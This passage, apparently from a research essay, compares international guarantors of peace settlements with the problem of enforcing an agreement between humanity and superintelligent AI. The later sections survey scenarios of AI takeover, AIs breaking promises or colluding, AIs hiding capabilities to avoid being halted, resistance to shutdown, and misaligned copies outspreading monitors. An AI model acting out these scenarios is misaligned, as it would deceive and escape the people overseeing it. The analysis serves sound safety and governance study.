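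The treaty also created the British-Irish Intergovernmental Conference, where Irish ministers can put forward views on Northern Irish matters that Britain still controls. The two governments must make determined efforts to resolve disagreements, but there is to be "no derogation from the sovereignty of either Government". Ireland can therefore insist on being heard but cannot veto a British decision. The treaty names no court for disputes, and when Ireland accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in 2011, it excluded disputes with Britain over Northern Ireland.

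The governments gave the most sensitive judgements to outsiders. A commission under a Canadian general, John de Chastelain, oversaw the disposal of paramilitary weapons, which allowed the Irish Republican Army (IRA) to disarm without surrendering to Britain. The IRA's political ally, Sinn Féin, joined the government in 1999, but the IRA missed the original disarmament deadline of May 2000 and did not finish until September 2005, when a Catholic priest and a Methodist minister also witnessed the process. The slow timetable avoided a confrontation like India's with the Tamil Tigers, but it gave unionists reason to doubt the IRA's intentions for years.

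From 2004 a second body, the Independent Monitoring Commission, reported on whether paramilitary groups were keeping their ceasefires. Britain appointed two of its four members, Ireland one and the United States one. It could recommend penalties for parties linked to violence, but the governments decided whether to impose them.

The United States did not sign the treaty and had no duty to enforce it. But a former American senator, George Mitchell, had chaired the talks, and later American envoys kept working with the parties. American influence was greatest with nationalists because Sinn Féin valued its access to Washington and to Irish-American donors. After the IRA was blamed for a huge bank robbery in December 2004, President George W. Bush did not invite Sinn Féin's leader, Gerry Adams, to the White House for St Patrick's Day. Ireland's prime minister, Bertie Ahern, said Sinn Féin's leaders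 must have known about the robbery in advance. Criticism from these two governments was harder for Sinn Féin to dismiss than criticism from Britain.

### When power-sharing stopped

In October 2002 police searched Sinn Féin's offices at Stormont, the seat of the Northern Ireland government, over an alleged IRA spy ring. Unionists threatened to walk out, so Britain suspended the institutions under a power Parliament had created in 2000 and governed directly from London. Ireland disputed Britain's right to suspend the institutions unilaterally. Britain also postponed an election in 2003 against the wishes of the Irish prime minister, Bertie Ahern.

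The two governments still worked together for most of the next four years. They met regularly in the Conference and set up the monitoring commission. In April 2006 Ahern and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, gave the parties until 24 November to agree on a government. If they failed, Britain and Ireland would manage the agreement together. This put pressure on the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), by then the largest unionist party, because it did not want Ireland to have a bigger role. At talks in St Andrews, Scotland, that October, the governments proposed that Sinn Féin support the police and that the DUP share power. Britain also agreed to give up its power of suspension. The new government took office in May 2007.

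Cooperation between Britain and Ireland was weaker when the DUP withdrew again in February 2022, this time over post-Brexit trade rules. Britain repeatedly postponed the deadline for a new election and cut Assembly members' pay, while civil servants ran the departments. Ireland wanted a larger say if the deadlock continued, but Britain ruled out joint authority. The deal that brought the DUP back in February 2024 was between the party and the British government, which promised simpler trade checks and a £3.3 billion financial package. Ireland then committed more than €800 million to cross-border projects.

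Northern Ireland had no working power-sharing government for about ten of the first 24 years, including 2017 to 2020, when it broke down again. The two governments helped restore it each time, and large-scale violence did not return during the gaps. The guarantee has clearly succeeded by Fortna's test of whether war returns, but the parties have often gone without the shared government they were promised.

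### Brexit sets the guarantors against each other

Britain and Ireland both belonged to the European Union in 1998, which made an open border between them easy to maintain. When Britain left, it agreed that Northern Ireland would continue to follow EU rules on goods. The land border could then stay open, but goods arriving from the rest of the United Kingdom needed checks. Most nationalists accepted this, while unionists thought it weakened their place in the United Kingdom. Ireland negotiated on the EU's side, opposite Britain, its fellow guarantor.

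In September 2020 the British government introduced a bill to override part of the deal, and one of its ministers admitted that this would break international law. The EU began legal action. Leading members of the US Congress warned that Britain would get no trade agreement if it endangered the Good Friday Agreement. Britain withdrew the disputed clauses in December. It tried again with another bill in 2022, but abandoned it the following February after negotiating softer rules with the EU in the Windsor Framework.

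Ireland could hardly have put this much pressure on Britain without the EU, but its EU membership also made it look less impartial to unionists. In December 2024 the Assembly voted by 48 to 36 to keep the trade rules, with no unionist votes in favour. The next vote is due in 2028, so the dispute that brought down the government in 2022 could easily return.

### The Legacy Act and Ireland's case at Strasbourg

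In 2023 Britain's Conservative government passed the Legacy Act, which offered conditional immunity for crimes committed during the Troubles and ended many inquests and civil cases. Ireland and the main parties in Northern Ireland opposed it. In January 2024 Ireland took Britain to the European Court of Human Rights, as it had in 1971 over the treatment of detainees. It argued that the Act violated the human rights convention that Britain had promised to uphold in Northern Ireland. The court can rule against a state and award compensation, but it cannot repeal an Act of Parliament.

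British politics and British courts moved faster than the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. A judge in Belfast ruled against the immunity scheme in February 2024, and the Labour Party, which had promised to repeal the Act, won power that July. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *NI Troubles Bill must improve to secure public support* (2026), domestic courts have found many of the Act's provisions incompatible with Britain's human rights commitments. In September 2025 the two governments agreed on a joint framework for new legislation, and Ireland said it would reconsider its case once Britain had implemented the framework. The case gave Britain another reason to keep its promises, but Ireland's influence on British policy is hard to separate from that of the courts and the election.

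The replacement, the Northern Ireland Troubles Bill, has nearly passed. The House of Commons approved it by 330 votes to 178 in October 2026, according to The Irish Times' *MPs back Northern Ireland Troubles Bill to deal with legacy of conflict* (2026). Slugger O'Toole's *MPs have declared victory for British restraint in the Troubles* (2026) considered its passage assured. The House of Lords debated its main principles on 2 December, and 4ni's *Lords Debate Northern Ireland Troubles Bill* (2026) says it would replace the provisions that courts had rejected and reform the commission that investigates past cases.

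Before a meeting of the Intergovernmental Conference in Dublin, British ministers stressed that the British and Irish governments should work "in lockstep" on the Troubles legislation, according to Irish Legal News' *UK and Irish Governments to discuss legacy of the Troubles*. Late changes to the bill, including one reported in The Irish Times' *British attorney general to approve future prosecutions of former UK soldiers* (2026), may test that cooperation. Jacobin's opinion article *The British State Is Dodging Accountability for the Troubles* (2026) argues that the changes will protect soldiers from any threat of prosecution. Conservatives instead complain that the bill does too little to protect veterans, according to The Irish Times' *Troubles legislation passes second reading in House of Lords despite Conservative amendment* (2026).

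The dispute still has a purpose even though the cases are old. In April 2026, a coroner gave verdicts on the killing of five people more than 50 years earlier (Uppal 2026, *Finding the Truth After Fifty Years*).

### Is Britain a guarantor or a party?

If a guarantor has to be an outsider, Britain does not qualify. It is sovereign in Northern Ireland, its soldiers fought the IRA, and its security forces killed about a tenth of those who died in the Troubles. Parliament can also change the laws that put the agreement into effect, as it did when it created the power to suspend the Assembly. On this view, Britain is one of the parties, and Ireland is the guarantor that has to hold it to its commitments.

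The argument that Britain is a party to the dispute rather than a guarantor is strongest on the legacy of the Troubles, where Britain's own conduct is at issue. Its attorney general belongs to the government, so the new rule would let a minister decide whether the state's own former soldiers can face trial. The argument is weaker on power-sharing, where Britain acts as a guarantor between unionists and nationalists. When they disagree, Britain can set deadlines, offer money and threaten to govern without them, and it has promised Ireland that it will support their agreement.

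The Ottoman government had a similar double role. Its troops had failed to protect Christians in 1860, yet it was responsible for making the new constitution work. In both places the sovereign did most of the daily enforcement, and other governments watched how it behaved.

### What a joint guarantee needs

A joint guarantee can work even if some guarantors would prefer another outcome, provided they expect the others to resist. Suppose a settlement is worth 30 to a guarantor. Taking control of the territory would be worth 60, but resistance from the other guarantors would reduce that by 50. The guarantor will respect the settlement only if it thinks the chance of resistance is above 60 percent. If control were worth only 20, it would respect the settlement even without any resistance.

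Mount Lebanon resembles the first case. France wanted more influence than the Règlement allowed, and before 1914 it had to expect opposition from the Ottomans and Britain, but by 1920 it no longer did. Northern Ireland is closer to the second case. Direct rule had been a burden for Britain, and Ireland had little to gain from taking in a large and hostile unionist population. Both governments preferred a shared local government to anything they could impose.

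In both places, the guarantors could accept the same outcome, and each could cause problems for another that broke the rules. At important moments, they also restrained the communities they favoured, as France did with Karam and Ireland with Sinn Féin. The guarantors of Cyprus, by contrast, wanted different outcomes.

The checks were very different. The European powers were stronger than the Ottoman sovereign and could threaten to intervene. Ireland is much weaker than Britain, so it has relied on courts, the EU and the United States to deter British breaches. Northern Ireland's parties also have far more power than the council in Mount Lebanon had, because either side can stop the government from working. The European guarantors could choose a new governor when the previous one's term ended, but Britain and Ireland have to persuade elected parties to return to office.

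The arrangement in Mount Lebanon ended when its guarantors went to war with each other. A war between Britain and Ireland is hard to imagine, so neglect is the more realistic danger for Northern Ireland. Their Intergovernmental Conference did not meet between 2007 and 2018, even though power-sharing had broken down again in 2017.

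## Could any enforcer outrank both humanity and superintelligent AI?

In Mount Lebanon and Northern Ireland, governments enforced settlements between communities much weaker than themselves. Superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than humans at practically every task, would be stronger than any government. It is hard to see who could hold such an AI to an agreement to share power with humanity.

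In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's account of war to an easier case, AI of roughly human-level power whose goals conflict with ours. Goldstein thinks humans and such an AI might fight even though some deal would be better for both. They could misjudge who would win, since AI abilities are hard to measure. Even if both sides knew the odds, two further problems would make a deal hard to trust.

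### Rapid shifts in power and missing focal points

AI systems tend to improve as developers add data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps. They could improve even faster if AI helps to build its successors. Humans would therefore expect any AI they bargained with to become much stronger.

Suppose humans and an AI must divide a prize worth 100 in each of two periods. A war in the first period would settle who gets both prizes but would destroy a fifth of each. Humans would win with probability 0.7, so war would be worth 0.7 × 80 × 2 = 112 to them and 48 to the AI. Giving humans 60 and the AI 40 in each period would be better for both.

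By the second period, however, the AI's chance of winning has risen to 0.9. Humans could then get only 0.1 × 80 = 8 by fighting, so the AI has no reason to offer them more. Even if it gave them the entire first-period prize, they would end up with only 108, which is less than they expect from attacking immediately, so they attack. If the AI's chance rose only to 0.6, they could count on 32 in the second period, and peace would be possible.

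Some of the most likely disputes would be about power itself, such as whether humans have the right to switch an AI off or whether the AI has the right to improve itself. A side that wins one of these rights weakens the other side. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, because even a limited concession shifts the balance of power.

The other problem concerns restraint. Enemies at war often spare cities or avoid poison gas without a formal agreement. The economist Thomas Schelling attributed this to focal points, conspicuous lines that each side expects the other to respect. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one does, it gets nothing and its opponent gets 0.3. With these numbers, a side does better by limiting the war only if its opponent is more likely than not to do the same.

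Many of the usual lines would mean little to an AI, which may have no civilians or cities to protect and may have data centres inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating new lines, perhaps by giving AI a territory such as Antarctica. Without new lines, a guarantor would also struggle to decide what counted as a breach.

Goldstein leaves out AI that is vastly stronger than humans because bargaining models would not apply to it, just as they do not apply to people who step on anthills. If an AI would win a war with probability 0.999, and the war would destroy only a thousandth of a prize worth 100, the AI would expect to get 99.8 by fighting, so it would give up at most 0.2 to avoid the war.

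A guarantor could increase the penalty for breaking the settlement, but only if it met Walter's conditions: a stake in the settlement, enough force and visible resolve. Force is the main obstacle, because no human institution would be stronger than superintelligent AI.

### Would the AI keep its word anyway?

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine an AI that humans can still shut down. The AI offers humans a share of the universe's resources if they let it become superintelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares would refuse because they think the AI would not keep its word. They argue that humans evolved a dislike of cheating because they dealt with the same people repeatedly, and that AI training is unlikely to produce the same instinct. Once the AI was superintelligent, nobody could punish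 it for breaking the deal.

Even a sincere promise from the AI would not help much, because humans could not tell it from a false one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to buying a used car that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. A buyer paying $8,000 needs to be more than 80 percent sure it works, and the salesman's assurances don't help. The AI could also be wrong about itself, much as a four-year-old cannot reliably promise what they will do as an adult.

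*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a similar difficulty between states: how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a country with overwhelming power, and that power may change what its leaders want. The problem therefore does not depend on how alien an AI's mind is.

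The claim that AI will lack any sense of honour is a prediction about what training will produce, and it could be wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, and that some European colonists mostly kept their treaties with Native Americans. Their point about the difficulty of telling honest AIs from dishonest ones is stronger, because it holds even if some AIs are honest.

### States acting together

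States would have their best chance before superintelligent AI exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Yudkowsky and Soares also work at the institute.

The coalition would ban training an AI with more than 10²⁴ calculations and would monitor runs above 10²². It would track down specialised AI chips and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored sites. Violators would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then tougher measures if those failed.

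Such a coalition could meet Walter's conditions. Its members would want to survive, they would be stronger than the companies and most of the states they had to restrain, and they would show they were serious by placing inspectors inside data centres. The United States and China would also watch each other, as the European powers did in Mount Lebanon.

Each guarantor government might gain enormously by secretly building the AI first, so the guarantors would also be the most likely violators. Greece, a guarantor of the settlement in Cyprus, likewise stood to gain by breaking it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that covert state projects could defeat such an agreement, and wrote in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to sign one.

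Enforcement gets harder over time. By an estimate the proposal cites, better methods cut the calculations needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After four years, a system that once took 10²⁴ calculations would take about 1.2 × 10²², barely enough to require monitoring. The proposal therefore includes limits on research as well, which would be unpopular and hard to police.

The agreement would bind the people who build AI rather than the AI itself. If someone had already trained a dangerous system, the coalition would also have to control its use, which a superintelligent system might prevent.

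*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) makes the best argument that human punishment could still work. In its example, a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals do not match what humans want, wants zinc that humans own. If it steals the zinc, they can accept the loss or spend resources to recover it and punish the AI. Their threat is credible if they would lose less by punishing the AI than by accepting the theft. A moderately powerful AI would then rather trade, even though it does not care about humans.

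That protection has gaps. If humans would lose 5 by punishing the AI, the AI can safely take 4 from them, perhaps repeatedly. As the AI grows stronger, that loss may rise to 50, and then the AI can take 40. The model also assumes that the AI cannot escape punishment, which is in doubt for a superintelligence.

### Courts and human go-betweens

Courts might at least make humans keep their promises to AI. Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* describes a company that wants safe, useful work from an AI and offers to pay it later. Because the law does not recognise the AI as a person, it cannot sue if the company fails to pay.

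The company therefore signs contracts with several people whom the AI trusts, preferably in different countries. Each of them publicly recommends that the AI work for the company. The company must pay them if the AI behaves well and would spend the money acceptably. They promise the AI that they will spend the money as it wishes, though no court could enforce that promise.

This scheme needs no new law, and an AI that expects payment has less reason to rebel. The scheme also addresses the AI's side of the commitment problem, which is that humans might switch the AI off or refuse to pay it once it had done the work.

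Readers of the proposal objected that a company that controls everything an AI sees could show it a fake contract, and Nardo has no good answer to this. They also objected that human judges may favour humans, and that bargaining might give a manipulative AI more influence over prominent people. Nardo has come to think that the scheme's credibility would come mostly from the go-betweens' honesty, and less from the courts.

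Punishing an AI that breaks its side of the deal is harder. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) considers confiscating its assets, banning it from certain activities or disabling it. Developers may not want to build in such penalties, the penalties may not deter an AI whose motives differ from ours, and it may be impossible to disable an AI more capable than humans.

A neutral party could instead hold a valuable deposit that the AI would lose if it cheated. Patell and Guest consider this arrangement for states and note that a strong enough state could seize the deposit. The holder could destroy it at the first sign of a breach, which would force a cheater to strike two targets at once. That might stop a state but is a much weaker obstacle to a superintelligence.

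Courts rely on states to enforce their rulings, so they cannot restrain an AI that states cannot restrain. Courts may also come to rely on AI to decide cases. Some American judges already use it to research cases and draft opinions, and Kolt warns that AI with influence over the law could soften the rules that apply to it.

Nardo's proposal is only for AIs that could not yet overpower humanity. For those AIs, it seems worth trying, because the sums could be small and the go-betweens could refuse to release money for anything dangerous.

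### Other AIs of similar strength

A rival superintelligence might have enough force to punish a breach. It could also have a reason to defend humanity if it feared that an AI strong enough to take over human territory would attack it next. Britain and the Ottomans had a similar reason to keep France from controlling Mount Lebanon.

But Britain and France settled their differences in 1919, and France then took over. AIs could likewise agree to divide what humans have. Yudkowsky and Soares think that superintelligences could make such deals securely. Two of them might build a third AI that both trusted, and gradually give it enough power to carry out their bargain. They might also inspect each other's reasoning. Researchers at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute wrote simple programs that cooperate only if they can prove that the other program will cooperate, and proved that two such programs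 cooperate with each other. Humans could not take part, because they cannot read an AI's mind well enough.

Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, is less sure that AIs would understand one another. Systems trained separately may be as opaque to each other as they are to us, and could be worse than humans at showing that they are honest, because humans share an evolutionary history. They might still make agreements through intermediaries. If A trusts B because they share components, and B trusts C because they have worked together, A and C can reach an agreement through B. Humans would have no obvious place in such a network.

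Goldstein suggests building AIs that think in very different ways, so that they find it hard to combine against humans. But market pressures may make AIs more alike. Kolt expects most AI agents to run on a handful of underlying models, in which case a flaw in one model would appear in many supposedly separate guarantors.

Suppose each AI has a 70 percent chance of siding with humans when another AI breaks the agreement, and the majority decides the outcome. If the AIs are independent, humans are safe 78 percent of the time with three of them and 90 percent with nine. If all nine share one model and always act alike, the figure stays at 70 percent. Adding independent AIs makes humans safer only if each is more likely than not to side with them. If each has only a 30 percent chance of doing so, nine AIs protect humans just 10 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for one.

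### A purpose-built guardian

Humans might instead build a superintelligent AI specifically to enforce the agreement. It would never have been a party to the dispute, and its makers could limit its mandate from the start.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) tests a similar idea, a superintelligent AI with authority over a narrow field such as checking treaty compliance. Human governments would keep all their other powers, could suspend or dissolve the AI's role, and would have to renew it periodically. Rost requires the arrangement to pass all six of the paper's tests.

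| Test | Question | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can people judge the reasons it gives for its decisions? | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Can people make it explain itself and penalise it? | Failure that technical progress might fix |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Unsolved, but technical progress might help |
| Non-domination | Can people prevent it from interfering in their lives at will? | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
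| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Resilience | Could other institutions carry on if it failed? | Structural failure that better design might fix |

A failure is structural if it would persist however people built the guardian. For example, even a kind guardian fails the standard of non-domination, because people are still at its mercy.

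The enforcer's mandate would also tend to grow. Legislatures might give it more tasks because it did the first ones well, a crisis might push it beyond its limits, and few problems fall within a single field. Rost thinks better design might help, because independent reviewers could enforce clear boundaries.

Rost compares the guardian with a central bank. Legislators can watch inflation, question the bank's governor and appoint a new one, so they still have some control if one of these checks fails. With a superintelligent guardian, the checks would all weaken together, because each requires overseers who can judge the guardian's work.

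One could object that the tests are rigged, since they come from democratic theory and Rost applies them to something that humans by definition cannot match. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests. Those results show that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but the guardian's failures on legitimacy and non-domination still follow almost directly from its definition. Rost also concedes that the legitimacy failure would become a technical problem if people could learn to follow the guardian's reasoning.

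Rost's verdict is generous in assuming that the guardian tries to do its job. It also covers only the guardian's relations with humans, but a guarantor would have to restrain another superintelligence as well.

In the most promising version, which Leskelä imagines, several AIs jointly build an arbitrator that only checks whether promises are sincere and leaves punishment to others. It would need to be far more capable than they are, and therefore expensive, though perhaps only until relations had settled down. If the AIs were about equally capable, none could secretly bias the arbitrator. Humans would be less capable, so they could not be sure the AIs had not biased it against humanity.

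### Who restrains the guardian?

Syria's army was strong enough to enforce the Taif Agreement, so it was also strong enough to run Lebanon. An enforcer with power over superintelligent AI would pose the same danger in a more extreme form.

If the AI has a strength of 100 and humanity has 80, a guardian needs more than 100 to restrain the AI, but humanity and the AI could defeat it together as long as it had less than 180. If humanity's strength is only 1, the guardian's must be between 100 and 101. Nobody could build a guardian that precisely, especially while the AI was still improving. As in Lebanon, the two weaker parties would also have to unite against the guardian, and it might ally with the AI first.

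A second guardian could watch the first, but it would have to be stronger, and it would need a guardian of its own. Several guardians of equal strength could restrain one another, but they might also collude, as any group of powerful AIs might. Past guarantors usually had to worry about other governments, as Syria did in Lebanon, but a guardian more powerful than both humanity and AI would not need anyone's goodwill.

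A guardian that outranked both humanity and the AI would have to be restrained by its own goals. If people knew how to build a superintelligence that would reliably protect them, they could build the original AI that way and would have little need for a guardian. A single narrow goal, such as upholding one agreement, may be easier to get right than everything a general-purpose AI needs, but the guardian would still be powerful enough to do great harm if its makers got that goal slightly wrong.

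### A later superintelligence as judge

One reader of Nardo's proposal suggested leaving disputes to a future superintelligence that humans had good reason to trust. Humans and today's AIs would make their deals directly, and the later AI would decide who had kept them. It could probably reconstruct what happened better than any court. An early AI might also take the later AI's judgement more seriously than a ruling from a legal system that could soon be obsolete.

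Whether this deters an AI depends on how likely a rebellion is to succeed. Suppose an AI will receive 20 for cooperating if the trusted judge ever comes to power, which it thinks is 80 percent likely. The expected value of cooperating is then 16. Rebellion is worth 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, so an AI with a 10 percent chance of success will cooperate, but one with a 50 percent chance will rebel. If it wins, it can make sure that the judge never exists.

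The judge also does not exist yet, so humans would have to make promises on its behalf, as if a government had pledged the troops of a country not yet founded. By the time the judge arrived, the early AI's help would be in the past, and the judge would gain nothing by rewarding that help unless it valued keeping other people's promises. The judge might never arrive, which would be a worse failure than the delay of the peacekeepers promised to Chad in 1979.

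### Bostrom's cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that something may already outrank both humans and any AI they build. He uses the term "cosmic host" for whatever beings have the most influence over the universe as a whole, which might be advanced civilisations, other superintelligences, a god, or the operators of a computer simulation in which we live. If these beings share norms, a new superintelligence would be prudent to respect those norms, since it might one day meet the beings or already be under observation.

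The idea appeals mainly because a superintelligence could not easily rule it out, and even a small chance of punishment by something far stronger might make the AI cautious. But *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the argument rests on poorly supported assumptions about what AIs and aliens would want and whether they would think alike. Even if such beings exist, their norms may not protect humans. Bostrom himself uses the idea to argue that humanity should not insist on its own norms at all costs. A guarantor also has to promise to enforce a particular settlement, and no cosmic host is known to have done so.

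## What could make an agreement with superintelligent AI hold without an enforcer?

If nobody can enforce an agreement between humanity and superintelligent AI, the agreement has to be self-enforcing, so that each side would lose by breaking it. States often make such agreements with one another. Walter lists some of their methods, including early warning systems, stronger defences, alliances, buffer zones, trade and threats to withhold something the other side needs.

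Walter's civil war cases offer a partial precedent. Parties that kept more of their own strength, as in Sudan in 1972, needed weaker outside guarantees. She also suggests that military stalemates make settlements easier because neither side expects to overpower the other.

The evidence is thin, but it suggests that humans should keep some means of helping or hurting an AI they make a deal with. But a superintelligent AI would be stronger than humans, which would end any stalemate, so humans would need it to have reasons to hold back.

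### Why a stronger AI might hold back

In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson starts with humans who can punish an AI for stealing their zinc, then removes the humans' protections one at a time.

Rival AIs may still protect people once the local AI is too strong to punish. If the local AI takes everything, people can move some of their production to the territory of a rival that takes less. Suppose the local AI would get 100 units of zinc by taking everything this year but only 20 a year afterwards, while moderate theft would bring it 60 every year. By Thompson's formula, it will choose moderation if it values next year's zinc at least half as much as this year's.

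If the AIs collude, or one of them dominates the rest, people have no better option to turn to. Thompson thinks a dominant AI would still tax people rather than ruin them, because people who lose everything have little reason to produce more. The same formula applies. An AI that can back itself up may expect to exist for a very long time, so Thompson expects it to be patient. It might commit to a fixed tax rate to encourage production. By the same reasoning, training AIs to care only about the short term could make them more dangerous.

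In the worst case, the AI has only one chance to take what people have. Thompson borrows a solution from research on trade with bandits in precolonial west-central Africa. People produce only enough to live on, which leaves little worth stealing, and offer to produce more if the AI pays in advance. Suppose people could produce extra zinc worth 50 to the AI, and the AI could get 30 by ignoring them and working on something else. It will pay as long as waiting for delivery reduces the zinc's value by no more than 40 percent.

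Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: humans cannot credibly punish the AI, they cannot escape to a rival, and the AI is short-sighted. But people could avoid the worst outcome and still fare badly. Thompson accepts that an AI with a lasting stake in human output might enslave people, and expects only that it would keep them fit enough to work. An AI that can enslave people can also force them to work, which undermines their threat to stop.

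This assumes the AI still wants what humans produce. In the example, ruining human production leaves the AI with 20 a year. If it could run the mines itself and get 60, it would gain nothing by holding back, however patient it was. Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI and suggests that humans could give it something in return for limiting the harm it does them, but it is unclear what they could offer an AI that wants nothing they have.

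### Contracts and property for AI

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Under current law, an AI is its owner's property. An owner would want to switch off or retrain an AI with unwanted goals, and a capable AI would have reason to resist. In the paper's illustration, humans and the AI each get a payoff of 3,000 if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

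A contract not to fight would not help, because a successful attack would destroy the courts meant to enforce it. But courts can enforce ordinary trades, such as a new vaccine in exchange for computing power, and the prospect of more trade keeps the two sides from fighting. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth more than a successful attack.

Salib and Goldstein do not discount the value of later trades, because they say doing so would only increase the number of trades required. That is true only if the discount is tiny. If each trade is worth less than 99.94 percent of the one before, even an endless series is worth less than 5,000. Trades would have to follow one another quickly, or both sides would have to be very patient. Even then, a side that expected an attack would do better by attacking too, so the rights make peace possible but do not guarantee it.

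Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to improve themselves, or to copy themselves without oversight, because a sudden gain in power could make an attack worthwhile again. Their evidence that trade promotes peace comes from humans. For example, Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. Such evidence is of little use for predicting how a trading partner would behave if it could do without the other side.

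Salib and Goldstein argue that humans might have something to sell even to an AI that was better at every task. In their example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 because she can earn $500 in that time. An AI short of computer chips might similarly hire people to maintain its servers and save its chips for work it valued more. But if it were short of energy, people would be a burden, because they need energy to live. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve.

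They also set aside AIs powerful enough to reliably overcome humanity, which "may simply not need anything from humans". Some superintelligent AIs might still need human labour and so fall within their argument. The proposal offers no protection if an AI does not need that labour.

### How much leverage humans need

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) asks when people would be better off than they were before AI. This test is stricter than Thompson's, since an AI could tax people heavily enough to leave them worse off than before without ruining them.

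The answer depends on three quantities. The AI's independence is the fraction of its full productivity it would keep without human cooperation. The damage humans can inflict is the fraction of the AI's full output they could destroy if talks failed. The AI's alignment is the weight it gives to human welfare rather than its own goal.

Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive when people use them, so people need a quarter of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. Suppose also that the AI cares nothing for people, and that a smaller share would sustain the human labour and institutions it uses. With all the resources and full human cooperation, the AI would produce 100, so if it gives people a quarter, it produces 75. The table compares that with what the AI would have if it refused to give them a quarter.

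| AI's independence | Output humans can destroy | AI's output if it refuses | Does it prefer to give humans a quarter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 60 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0 | 80 | No |
| 0.8 | 10 | 70 | Yes |
| 1.0 | 20 | 80 | No |
| 1.0 | 30 | 70 | Yes |

Trade alone can secure humans a quarter of output only while the AI could produce less than 75% of that output without them. If the AI could produce all of it without humans, they must be able to destroy more than a quarter of its output for the agreement to hold.

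Even when the AI would rather give up a quarter than have no deal, it may be able to offer less. If it has most of the bargaining power, it need only give people enough to keep them working, or as much as they would have if talks failed, whichever is more. Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of assumptions, leaving out any damage humans could do. In 62 percent of them, some division left both sides better off, but an AI with no concern for people agreed to such a division in only 37 percent. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

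Competition between AIs for human partners can raise people's share only to the value of their cooperation, so it helps less than one might expect from Thompson's model. If the AIs' independence is 0.9, people would get at most a tenth of all resources, well short of the quarter they need.

Higher human productivity would help more. If AI made resources 50 times as productive in human hands, people would need only 2 percent of them. If that 2 percent could also sustain their work, exchange could protect people until the AI's independence reached 0.98. But people will always need some land, food and energy, so their share cannot shrink forever. At full independence, an AI that did not care about them would lose by giving them anything, unless they could threaten it.

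Threats are also likely to weaken with time. The power to destroy 30 units of output threatens 30 percent of an economy that produces 100, but only 3 percent of one that produces 1,000. Mohseni assumes without proof that humans' ability to do damage will not keep pace with AI. The assumption seems reasonable for a superintelligent AI, which would also have good reason to disarm humans if only their threats made it share.

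Mohseni accepts that an AI that needed nothing from people might leave them alone if it could get what it wanted without taking anything they have. But an AI with unlimited goals would also want their land and energy, and it could outbid them for both without violence.

### Why alignment brings back the need for an enforcer

Once humans have too little leverage, they depend on the AI's alignment. Suppose the AI in the example is fully independent and has all the bargaining power. By Mohseni's formula, human welfare must have at least 87 percent of the weight in the AI's decisions if it can turn each unit of resources into 10 units of its goal, and at least 98.5 percent if it can produce 100 units. These numbers depend on how one measures the two sides' welfare. But if more capable AIs always have more use for extra resources, the requirement approaches 100 percent as capability grows. An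 AI whose goals could be satisfied might need much less alignment.

Mohseni recommends getting commitments from AI while humans can still halt its development, because later terms would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power. However, capable AIs that expect humans to halt them have a reason to hide their abilities, even if they are aligned. People may therefore not know when their last chance to bargain has come.

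The alignment also has to last as developers copy and modify AI systems, because versions that keep more resources for themselves may spread faster. If aligned AIs leave a quarter of their resources to people and misaligned ones leave nothing, misaligned AIs will spread unless they expect to lose at least a quarter of their resources in penalties. If monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs and confiscate 40 percent of the resources of those they catch, the average penalty is 20 percent, which is too low. Confiscating 80 percent would raise the average to 40 percent and stop the spread.

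Somebody therefore has to find and punish misaligned AIs. This need not be a single guarantor, since Mohseni also counts it as punishment when developers retire a misaligned AI or customers stop using it. But they can punish an AI only while they have some power over it, and alignment matters most when they have lost that power.

If AIs did the monitoring, misaligned AIs would weaken it as they spread. With the stronger penalty in the example, they would take over once they made up more than 37.5 percent of the AI population. A superintelligent AI that controlled its own copying might prevent this by checking each copy's goals, but people would then have to trust it to police itself. Laws strong enough to bind AI after humans had lost their leverage would raise the same difficulty because, as Mohseni writes, "binding institutions move the alignment question to the enforcer".

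Mohseni advises drawing the monitors from outside the AI population they watch. The obvious outsiders are humans, who would have to catch AIs far more capable than themselves.
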